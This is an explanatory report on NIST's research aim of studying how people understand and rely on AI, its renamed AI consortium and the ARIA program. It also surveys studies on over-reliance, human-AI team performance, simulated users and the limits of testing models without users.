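# How people understand and rely on AI systems: NIST's research aim and its ARIA evaluation program

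## What did NIST ask researchers to study, and what became of the request?

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901, is the United States government's measurement agency and part of the Department of Commerce. It keeps the country's official time with atomic clocks, and The National (2026) credits it with setting American standards for data encryption, mobile phones and the internet. According to an older NIST program plan, the agency's purpose is to promote innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement science, standards and technology. NIST produces methods, definitions and voluntary guidance, and companies and other agencies choose whether to use them. It does not license AI products or take them off the market.

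Evaluations of AI systems have mostly tested the software, by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. It is harder to measure how people understand the software and what they do with its answers. NIST put that subject on its agenda in November 2023, in a single line of a government notice. It also runs a program, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), that tests AI applications together with the people using them.

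### The notice of November 2023

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI. Within two days, at a summit in Britain, the government had announced a US AI Safety Institute led by NIST. On 2 November NIST invited outside organisations to join a consortium that it described in a press release as a core element of the new institute (NIST, 2023).

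NIST published its formal invitation, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (88 FR 75276). It is more a call for members than a research plan. Companies, universities, non-profits and other agencies could write in offering expertise, data, models or space to host researchers, and NIST would choose among complete letters on a first come, first served basis. Each member would sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a standard contract for joint work between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. By law, the laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities under a CRADA, but it cannot pay the partner.

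The notice lists nine tasks. Eight begin with the word "develop" and involve recognisable products: guidelines, benchmarks, testing environments, tools for authenticating digital content, and criteria for workforce skills. Task 8 is to explore "the complexities at the intersection of society and technology", which includes studying "how humans make sense of and engage with AI in different contexts", but the notice does not elaborate.

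NIST also listed 17 areas of expertise it wanted members to bring, three of which relate directly to task 8. Human-AI teaming and interaction is the study of how people and AI systems share a job. Psychometrics is the measurement of things nobody can observe directly, such as an attitude or an ability, usually through questionnaires and tests. The third, socio-technical methodologies, is explained below. The press release named only seven of the 17 areas as examples, including human-AI teaming and socio-technical methodologies, so NIST probably didn't treat the human side as an afterthought.

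Still, the notice gives no method, budget, deadline for results or measure of success for any of the nine tasks. This matters most for task 8. It is easy to check whether a guideline has been written, but exploring a complexity has no definite end, so anyone judging the consortium's progress on task 8 first has to decide what the task was.

Researchers can reasonably split the study of how people understand and rely on an AI system into three questions: what people believe about the system, what they do with its output, and what happens as a result. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to give a small child. The parent may believe that the chatbot looked up the dose in a medical reference, when it actually composed an answer from patterns in its training data. A researcher could learn about that belief through an interview or a questionnaire. To learn whether the parent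 gives the dose, checks the packet or rings a pharmacist, the researcher has to observe or log the parent's behaviour. Finding out whether the child gets the right amount requires a record of what happened afterwards.

The questions are kept separate because the answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. A parent who thinks poorly of chatbots may still follow one's advice at three in the morning. Another may follow it without a second thought and come to no harm because the advice was right. Asking people only how much they trust a system therefore reveals little about how often they act on its advice, and measuring how often they act on it reveals nothing about harm unless somebody also checks the advice.

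### What "different contexts" means for measurement

Researchers call a system sociotechnical when its results depend both on a technology and on the people and organisations using it. The idea comes from research on work after the Second World War, when the Tavistock Institute in London studied British coal mines that had brought in new machinery. Many of the mines had replaced small teams that did the whole job with shifts that each did one part of it, and they got disappointing results from the machinery. Mines that kept mixed, self-organising teams got better results from similar equipment.

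The same thing can happen with an AI model. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about drug doses and gets 20 wrong. In a hospital, a pharmacist checks every answer before anyone uses it and catches 18 of the errors, so two wrong doses reach patients. On a public website, people read the answers themselves. Half of those who get a wrong answer check the packet and notice the error, so ten wrong doses get through. The model is 98% accurate in both places. Now suppose that after months of almost always correct answers, the pharmacist starts to skim and catches only eight errors. Twelve wrong doses get through, so the hospital does worse than the website, even though it uses the same model and has a trained professional checking the answers. "Different contexts" in task 8 has to cover changes like this over time as well as differences between places.

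NIST's definition of risk can account for how and where people use a model. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that NIST released in January 2023 to help organisations manage the risks of their AI systems, defines risk as a combination of how probable an event is and how large its consequences would be. In the example, the event is a patient taking a wrong dose. Its probability depends on the model's error rate and on who checks the answer and how carefully. Its consequences depend on the setting, since a hospital can treat an overdose sooner than a family at home can. The error rate is therefore only one part of the risk. NIST came close to acknowledging this in its 2023 notice, which said that putting the framework into practice would require better ways of evaluating AI systems.

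Three kinds of test are common in this field, and they differ mainly in what they require of people. A benchmark compares models by scoring them on a fixed set of test items, and it usually needs no users. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make a system break its rules, for example by coaxing it into giving out information it should withhold. They act as attackers, unlike most users. In field testing, people use an application for an ordinary task and report how it went. Field testing comes closest to what task 8 describes, but it is slow and expensive because every data point takes somebody's time.

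### The consortium under a new name

The consortium began work in January 2024 and launched with about 200 members. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and President Donald Trump revoked it after returning to office in January 2025. Early that year, NIST sent members a revised agreement. According to EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*, a repost of a WIRED report, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It also dropped the work on authenticating content, which had been task 6, and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". Later in 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

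On 29 May 2026, a second Federal Register notice (91 FR 32007) renamed the consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and revised the scope of its research. The abstract of NIST (2026) cites a 2020 statute, a Trump executive order of January 2025 and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 list of AI policies, as the basis for the change. The consortium by then had more than 280 members, who had to sign an amendment but did not have to reapply.

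Six task groups now divide the work, according to NIST's announcement. One writes early drafts of standards for testing AI systems, which then go to private standards bodies. Another produces templates for documenting datasets and models, and a third looks for gaps in the science of evaluation. A group called BENGAL works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning in language models. The chemical and biological security group is revived from the old consortium. The last, the Annotation for AI Risks & Validity group, helps develop a tool kit for assessing risks and impacts, for use in ARIA. (Annotation here means people labelling records of what an AI system said and did, so that others can count and compare them.) In its *AI Consortium FAQs* from July 2026, NIST expected activity to "resume in earnest"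 in August.

None of the six groups has human understanding of AI as its stated subject. The abstract of the 2026 notice does not mention task 8, and it is unclear whether the full text does. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026) lists 13 focus areas, including healthcare, cybersecurity, evaluation methods and post-deployment monitoring, but it is a website's summary and much weaker evidence than the notice itself. Monitoring systems after release could well include watching how people use them, though the summary does not mention this. The list also includes authenticating digital content, which was reportedly dropped from the agreement in 2025, so a topic missing from one document can return in a later one.

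The clearest sign of a change is in the expertise NIST asks for. Its current call for members, which NIST last updated on 20 October 2026, lists 11 areas, down from 17 in the 2023 notice. The list keeps psychometrics and adds one area, security vulnerabilities, but omits human-AI teaming, socio-technical methodologies, red teaming, fairness, safety, and trustworthy and responsible AI. NIST posted the page in December 2025 and has revised it since, so the date of the cuts is uncertain. The page also uses "super intelligence" wherever the 2023 text had "AI", which is almost certainly only a change of wording. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) describes an executive order of 29 September 2026 that tells federal agencies to make this replacement while leaving legal definitions alone for now. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported in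 December that some agencies still write "AI".

NIST explains the renaming as an expansion. The consortium will keep some of its earlier work ("much" of it, according to the July FAQs) and add innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI technology. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* instead describes the new name as part of a broader move away from safety under Trump, and The National notes that many see the administration's AI policy as a reaction against Biden's. Both readings have some support. Chemical and biological security was a safety topic in 2023 and remains one despite the new name, and the same is true of BENGAL's work on leaks and attacks. But NIST also removed seven kinds of expertise from its list, which it would not have needed to do if it were only adding goals.

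For task 8, the word "safety" matters less than those cuts, because interest in how people use AI has partly moved to work on productivity and adoption. In March 2026 slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) listed its duties under the Action Plan, which include measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks in fields such as healthcare, energy and agriculture. It was also planning workshops to collect examples of successful and unsuccessful adoption. This research has to observe people working with AI and would help show what happens when they use it. There is less need for it to cover what they believe about the system, or whether they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A firm's output can rise while its staff let through more errors than before, and a productivity figure would reflect that only if somebody also checked the quality of the work. The slides listed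 a revised Risk Management Framework as still to come. The Action Plan calls for removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, and the slides mention no change to its definition of risk.

It is hard for an outsider to judge how much the consortium did about task 8 before the renaming. The 2023 notice promised "open and transparent" work, but FedScoop found that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. The new rules are unlikely to make the consortium's work easier to follow. NIST will give the complete list of activities to members, and the amended agreement limits members to one prescribed public statement about the consortium, although they may share NIST's own announcements and submit opinion pieces for clearance. ARIA is easier to examine because NIST has published its methods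 and pilot results. The March slides still listed ARIA among the agency's active research.

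## What is known about how people trust and rely on AI?

Psychologists and engineers in the field of human factors studied how people depend on machines long before chatbots existed, mostly in cockpits, on ships and in factory control rooms. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley described two opposite failures. Misuse is relying on automation so much that the operator stops monitoring it properly or lets it bias a decision, and disuse is relying on it too little. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

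Lee and See argued that designers should aim for trust that matches what the automation can do. Operators rarely understand a complex system completely, so they rely on trust for the parts they don't understand. More trust might have helped in the paper mills, but it would not have helped the crew of the Royal Majesty, who already relied too much on the ship's automation.

### Trust, reliance and mental models

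In this literature, trust is an attitude towards a system, and reliance is acting on its output. A mental model is a person's belief about how the system works. According to Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), an accurate mental model lets an operator understand and predict what the system will do. In the example of the parent with the sick child, the parent's belief that the chatbot looked up the dose is a mental model, their confidence in the answer is trust, and giving the dose is reliance.

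The three tend to move together, but not always. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people to judge whether a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions were right, and then to answer the questions themselves. When the wording of an answer reflected how confident the model was, people were better at judging when to doubt it, but their own answers were no more accurate because they had no better answer to give.

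### The arithmetic of reliance

Over-reliance can be defined as the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and under-reliance as the share of right advice that a person rejects. Suppose an AI gives advice on 100 yes/no cases and is right in 80 of them. Ana follows 90% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. She gets 72 cases right by following right advice and 2 by rejecting wrong advice, for a total of 74. She would have gotten 80 by accepting everything. Ben follows 95% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice, so he gets 76 cases right by following advice and 10 by rejecting it, for a total of 86.

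Ana follows the AI in 90 cases and Ben follows it in 86, so they rely on it about equally often. Someone who followed it in 86 randomly chosen cases would score only about 72. Ben differs in that he can tell good advice from bad at least some of the time, and measuring how much he trusts the AI would not reveal this.

If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, and a person's under-reliance is *u* and over-reliance is *o*, the person's score is *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*). The person beats the AI alone only if (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*) is larger than *pu*, which means they catch more wrong answers than they spoil right ones. This gets harder as the AI improves. If Ben uses a system that is right in 95 cases out of 100, with the same habits he catches 2.5 errors on average but spoils 4.75 right answers. He now scores 92.75, a little over two points below the AI alone, whereas with the earlier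 system he scored six points above it.

Yes/no questions also make people's judgment look better, because rejecting a wrong answer automatically gives the right one. Steyvers and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with four options. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions. The model was right on around 50% of all the questions, so people did pick out its weaker answers, but overruling it still lowered their accuracy.

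### NIST's work on trust and use

*Trust and Artificial Intelligence* (Stanton and Jensen, 2021), a NIST draft from March 2021, proposes modeling a user's trust in a system as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: the user's general readiness to trust AI, and how trustworthy the system seems to that user in a particular setting. The second number combines the user's experience with the system and the user's view of nine technical characteristics, including accuracy, safety, privacy and explainability. Each characteristic contributes its importance to the user, as a share of the total for all nine, multiplied by its sufficiency. Sufficiency is the characteristic's measured value divided by the risk of the setting, rated from 1 to 10.

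Stanton and Jensen apply this to two invented users of systems that are both 90% accurate. For a doctor in a critical care unit, the risk is 10, so the sufficiency of the accuracy is 0.9 / 10 = 0.09. For a student choosing music, the risk is 2, so the sufficiency is 0.45. After weighting by importance, accuracy contributes 0.011 to the doctor's view of the system and 0.092 to the student's. (The draft gives the doctor's weight as 0.12, but 9 / 65 is 0.138, which makes the correct contribution about 0.012.) The example makes the sensible point that the same accuracy may satisfy one person and alarm another.

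Oddly, the formula caps trust at 0.1 when the risk is 10, even for a flawless system, because the importance weights add up to 1. Stanton and Jensen offered the equations only as an illustration and listed the open questions, including how to rate risk at all. A larger limitation is that the model predicts how much a person will trust a system but has no term for whether the person can tell its good answers from its bad ones. NIST withdrew the draft in January 2023 without giving a reason in the notice, and keeps the project's web page "for historical purposes".

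NIST's Generative AI Profile, published in July 2024 as a companion to its risk framework, gives over-reliance more prominence. This part of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists 12 risks, including "Human-AI Configuration", which covers interactions in which people over-rely on a system, defer to it because it is automated, avoid it without good reason, treat it as human or become emotionally entangled with it. The category includes both misuse and disuse, and its last two concerns would have made little sense for the automated systems in a paper mill.

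*AI Use Taxonomy* (Theofanos, Choong and Jensen, 2024), another NIST publication, sorts what AI contributes to people's tasks into 16 activities, such as content creation, decision making, monitoring and recommendation. A task can combine several of them. Theofanos and colleagues expect each activity to need its own measures but leave these to future research. Jensen, who also worked on the trust draft, later co-wrote the planning manual for ARIA.

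### Do people and AI do better together?

Separating activities matters. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The paper compared them using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

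On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Compared with the better of the two, the combination did worse in tasks where people chose among fixed options (−0.27) and better in tasks where they created something (0.19), although that gain is based on only 34 results and could be chance.

Relative skill mattered even more. Combining humans and AI improved performance when the human was better at the task (0.46) and reduced it when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers suggest that people who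 are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with the results.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The same team's follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experimenters had tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the two reviews found the same pattern, and they have almost no studies in common.

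The 2024 and 2026 analyses disagree about explanations. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers move on to other questions. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting. The newer result doesn't show that explanations help people tell good AI advice from bad, because scores would also rise if explanations simply persuaded people to follow a strong AI more often.

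### Can users tell when a chatbot is wrong?

Steyvers and colleagues measured most directly how well people can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Across their experiments, 301 people saw questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal confidence, which the participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

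Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that studies have found users taking fluent prose or citations as a sign of accuracy. The University of Oxford reported that users in an experiment on medical advice also struggled to tell good information from bad.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments to test whether practice with a particular system helps people judge how far to trust it. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. Depending on the group, the chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The last conversation tested how far participants would still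 follow it.

When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people followed the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful one 38% and the unhelpful one 48%, a difference too small to show a preference for either. So people can learn which chatbot to believe, but they did not learn it from the conversations alone.

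Even the result with feedback is probably optimistic about everyday use. People can quickly tell that a chatbot is always wrong once they see the correct answers. But if a chatbot is right 95% of the time, there is about a 77% chance that five answers in a row contain no errors, so a user could check all five and learn only that the chatbot seems reliable.

### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Warning people that AI can make mistakes does not seem to protect them from those mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports that the familiar disclaimer failed in a randomised trial. Training is not a reliable defence either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors reasoned significantly worse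 about six invented cases than those whose suggestions were free of errors. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested financial incentives in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. In five experiments, 3,132 participants answered questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose details that the AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, access to the AI raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

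The researchers then offered some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with access to the AI consulted it less (4.5 times in six questions instead of 5.3), got 16% of answers right instead of 11%, and declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%. People with no AI and no money at stake still did better, with 28% right. The experiment does not show that payment made anyone better at telling good advice from bad. Nearly all the advice was wrong, so the best strategy was to distrust all of it, which would be a bad strategy in ordinary use.

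A more promising approach is for the system to express uncertainty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites earlier work in which this reduced over-reliance. Steyvers and colleagues found that people thought an answer less likely to be correct when it began with "I am not sure". People also became better at telling right answers from wrong when such wording matched the model's internal confidence. But the researchers showed this second effect by selecting, after the fact, responses in which the two happened to match, so no participant used a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence.

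Candour also has limits, because models cannot fully separate their right answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts this ability at roughly 0.70 to 0.85, on the same scale as above. In one of the paper's examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by having it stay silent when unsure would mean withholding more than half of its correct answers.

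Quick feedback on whether the advice was right has the clearest effect on whose advice people follow of any remedy tested so far. It is also the hardest to provide, because people who could easily check the answer often wouldn't need to ask.

### From autopilots to chatbots

The older research offers useful terms, but its numbers probably do not apply to chatbots. An autopilot does one job, and a crew can learn over the years how well it does it. A chatbot may be excellent at chemistry but very bad at questions about the colour of a cartoon turtle, so there is no single level of reliability for a user's trust to match. Chatbots also argue for their answers, and Jones and colleagues found that conversations with them were substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of which answer was correct. Earlier experiments on decision aids used something closer to bare statements.

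Research also conflicts on whether people start out too trusting or too suspicious of machines. Stanton and Jensen cite work suggesting that people expect automation to be flawless and so punish its errors more harshly than a human's. Earlier experiments have found both aversion to algorithms and a preference for them. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants followed chatbots more than human advisers (83% against 65%). Their reliance on the chatbots tended to start high and fall only when they saw evidence of mistakes. These participants were students discussing puzzles for course credit, however, and may not behave as pilots would. The kind of participant can matter. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people recruited through online crowdwork sites benefited less from AI than others did.

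AI agents carry out long tasks by themselves while the user mostly watches, which may make the problem more like the one in cockpits again. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. Those who missed the defects were often highly confident, having run only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, experienced developers take similar shortcuts by assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

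*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. Users missed small but important errors in the standard log of the agent's steps, so the researchers built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions explicitly. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

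## Why can a test of the model alone mislead?

Model-only testing means judging a model by its responses to prepared inputs, with no real user. Its main weakness, as the hospital and website example showed, is that a score describes only the output, while the result also depends on whether a person sees that output, how they interpret it and what they do next.

People can also change the AI's answer. The formula for reliance in the previous section used a fixed accuracy, *p*, for the AI, but a chatbot's answer depends on what its user types, and users leave things out. If a parent asks about a painkiller without giving the child's weight, the model may give a worse answer than it gave to the complete question in the benchmark.

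Few people would dispute this, but it is harder to say how large the effect is and whether measuring it justifies the cost of recruiting people.

### Three versions of the argument

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) draws on safety engineering, where checking each part of a system separately works poorly once people and software interact in many ways. The paper proposes testing at three layers: what the AI can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society, the economy and the environment. For example, researchers can measure how often a model gets facts wrong, but whether anyone believes the errors depends on who is using the application and how clearly it labels AI content. Wider damage depends on factors such as whether a society has fact-checking institutions.

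Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind call capability tests "critical, but insufficient". They collected the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most tested only capability. That survey is three years old, so the proportion may have changed.

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) argue in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from a vague idea, such as fairness, to a test, without first defining what the test should measure. Social scientists, who have long had to measure things like ideology and democracy, write an explicit definition first. An expanded version of the paper, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of text that demeans social groups. Researchers would choose the groups and list linguistic patterns to count, such as comparing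 a group to animals, before writing instructions for annotators and collecting scores.

The paper also lists seven ways to check whether a measurement is valid. One is predictive validity, or whether a score predicts what it should. A benchmark for medical helpfulness would do badly if its scores did little to predict whether users chose the right dose. The same standard also applies to studies with people, so a trial with a thousand users is not much use if it measures trust with a bad questionnaire.

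Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Reality Check*, distinguish a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term consequences of using it (second-order effects) and from broader changes in society (third-order effects). They match these effects to kinds of evaluation. Benchmarks can measure how often a system gives the most accurate answer, but finding out whether AI assistants improve the quality of people's work requires evidence from people using them. NIST's ARIA program is one attempt to collect such evidence.

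Two of the same researchers later helped design a test of over-reliance for a hypothetical school. In *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, Briggs, Westling and Skeadas suggest having students take a quiz that an AI system writes and marks. If the AI marks a correct answer wrong, evaluators would note whether the student objects or accepts the mark. There are no results yet.

### An experiment with and without users

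These papers argue mostly from principle. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, tested the argument by having people answer benchmark questions in conversation with a chatbot. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a widely used benchmark, and recruited 650 people online for the main study. Each person answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. For those nine, some people had to try each question themselves before using the chatbot, and others could use it right away. Everyone earned $5 plus ten cents for each right answer. The researchers also tested each model without a user, asking it every question 50 times.

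The usual benchmark method, which makes the model reply with a single letter, poorly predicted how well people did with the chatbot. Its scores were off by an average of 21 percentage points across the subjects and models. When the researchers let the models answer freely, as chatbots normally do, the average error fell to 10 points. So a better test of the model alone removed about half of the error.

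The remaining difference was large enough to matter. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when both models answered freely without users. With users, its lead was nine points if people went straight to the chatbot and five if they tried the question themselves first. A company choosing between a large, expensive model and a small, cheap one might reasonably make a different choice after seeing the results with users.

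An invented example shows how a lead can shrink like this. Suppose two models answer 90% and 65% of complete questions correctly, but only 75% and 60% of the vaguer questions that users ask. Users accept all the right answers. They also correct a fifth of the strong model's failures, which adds 5 points, and two-fifths of the weak model's more obvious failures, which adds 16. The final scores are 80% and 76%, so the lead shrinks from 25 points to 4.

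Chang and colleagues found both effects in the conversations. GPT-4o answered some questions correctly all 50 times without a user, yet people ended up with the wrong answer to these questions in more than 300 conversations. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In most cases the person had not typed in the original question or a close paraphrase. Often they asked a related but ambiguous question that left out a fact needed to solve the problem.

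Most of these people never received the good advice that the benchmark had measured. This failure differs from those in the previous section because most of them neither rejected good advice nor followed bad advice that the benchmark would have revealed. Warnings and training about over-reliance would not fix it, but a chatbot that asked for missing details might.

People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. For GPT-4o, the figures were 15% and 57%. AI helped people far more often than it hurt them. When people tried a question first, AI led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

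The participants answered questions that someone else had chosen, for small rewards, and might behave differently with a problem of their own. Bean and colleagues made a similar comparison for medical advice with about 1,300 participants, and stated the result in their paper's title, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. Both experiments used models that are now old.

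### Newer models and practical work

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. It was an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI help. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. They worked on difficult questions and computer tasks relevant to biological security, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Participants with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also scored higher than experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had no AI and at most 30 minutes per question.

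Even so, the models often did better alone than the novices did with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not getting the best out of the models. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their reviews. So stronger models did not eliminate the gap between model tests and human results, at least among novices.

Results can be worse when people have to use the answer in physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a real laboratory. Novices with AI got further through the experimental procedures, but AI did not raise the share who finished in time. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. The researchers warn that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much AI helps in the laboratory.

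Something similar seems to happen in software companies. In research that MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. The research did not compare a model with its users, and the difference could have several causes, such as slow reviews or a lack of demand. But measuring only the code would have greatly overestimated the effect on finished products.

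### Can software play the user?

Recruiting real users is expensive, so many researchers have a second language model play the user. Chang and colleagues tried this on their own questions. For GPT-4o, their simulator's results had a correlation of 0.41 with those of real users, where 1 would be a perfect match. Giving the model the question directly did better, at 0.49. The simulator rarely made the mistakes that people make, so its scores were too high. Training it on real conversations raised the correlation to 0.63. But for Llama, the trained simulator reached 0.65, hardly better than the 0.61 from a test with no user.

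Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop while a language model simulates the customer. They had 451 people take the customer's role across 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. Their index averages six scores out of 100. Four measure how closely a simulator's behaviour matches that of people, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares the ratings that customers give the agent. The best simulator scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

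Agents succeeded more often with the artificial customers than with people because the artificial customers were easier to serve. They gave all their details at once, stayed cooperative, and quietly tried something else when the agent made a mistake, whereas a person might have complained. Using a more capable model to play the customer did not reliably help.

The error from using simulated users varies, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed number of points. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users gave results that were too high on moderately difficult tasks and too low on the hardest ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025), which used 909 real conversations about mathematics tutoring and writing documents, found that giving a simulator a profile of a user improved it. But a simulated user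 may sound natural and still approve broken work, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out. To study over-reliance, researchers would need a simulator that misses the same errors that people miss.

### The case for testing models alone

The simplest argument for testing a model alone is that it costs less to repeat. Once a benchmark exists, researchers can run it on every new version of a model under the same conditions, and others can repeat the test. A human study needs new participants each time, and its results may be out of date before they are published. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 when Zhang and colleagues were halfway through collecting data. The laboratory trial has "Mid-2025" in its title and came out in February 2026. By December 2026, developers had replaced all the main models in these experiments with newer ones.

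Researchers can reduce this problem but not remove it. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. The solutions they describe include standard task libraries and testing software with recorded versions, which would make it easier to repeat a study with a new model. In *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) adapt standards from medicine, psychology and other fields that have run trials for longer. A study's findings about people may also last longer than its scores, since people probably still leave important facts out of their questions even though GPT-4o is obsolete.

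A second argument is that before releasing a model, its developer needs to know what dangerous help a skilled and determined person could get from it. The average result of untrained volunteers could be falsely reassuring. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, testing only novices would often have understated the models' knowledge.

People using a model can also do better than the model does alone, so a model-only score is not a strict upper limit. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model almost never got right without a user but that people using it answered correctly. In nearly half of these conversations, the model itself had produced the right answer, apparently because of how the person had asked. For abilities that require practical skill, a model-only test can instead overestimate what people can do with the model, as the laboratory trial suggests. A developer worried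 about a catastrophe can reasonably accept an overestimate, because overestimating a danger usually does less harm than missing it. This justifies testing the model first and rigorously, but not treating its score as a measurement of the risk.

The third argument is that when an AI agent does most of a job by itself, a test without a user is closer to real use than it was for a chatbot. This argument has become much stronger recently. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

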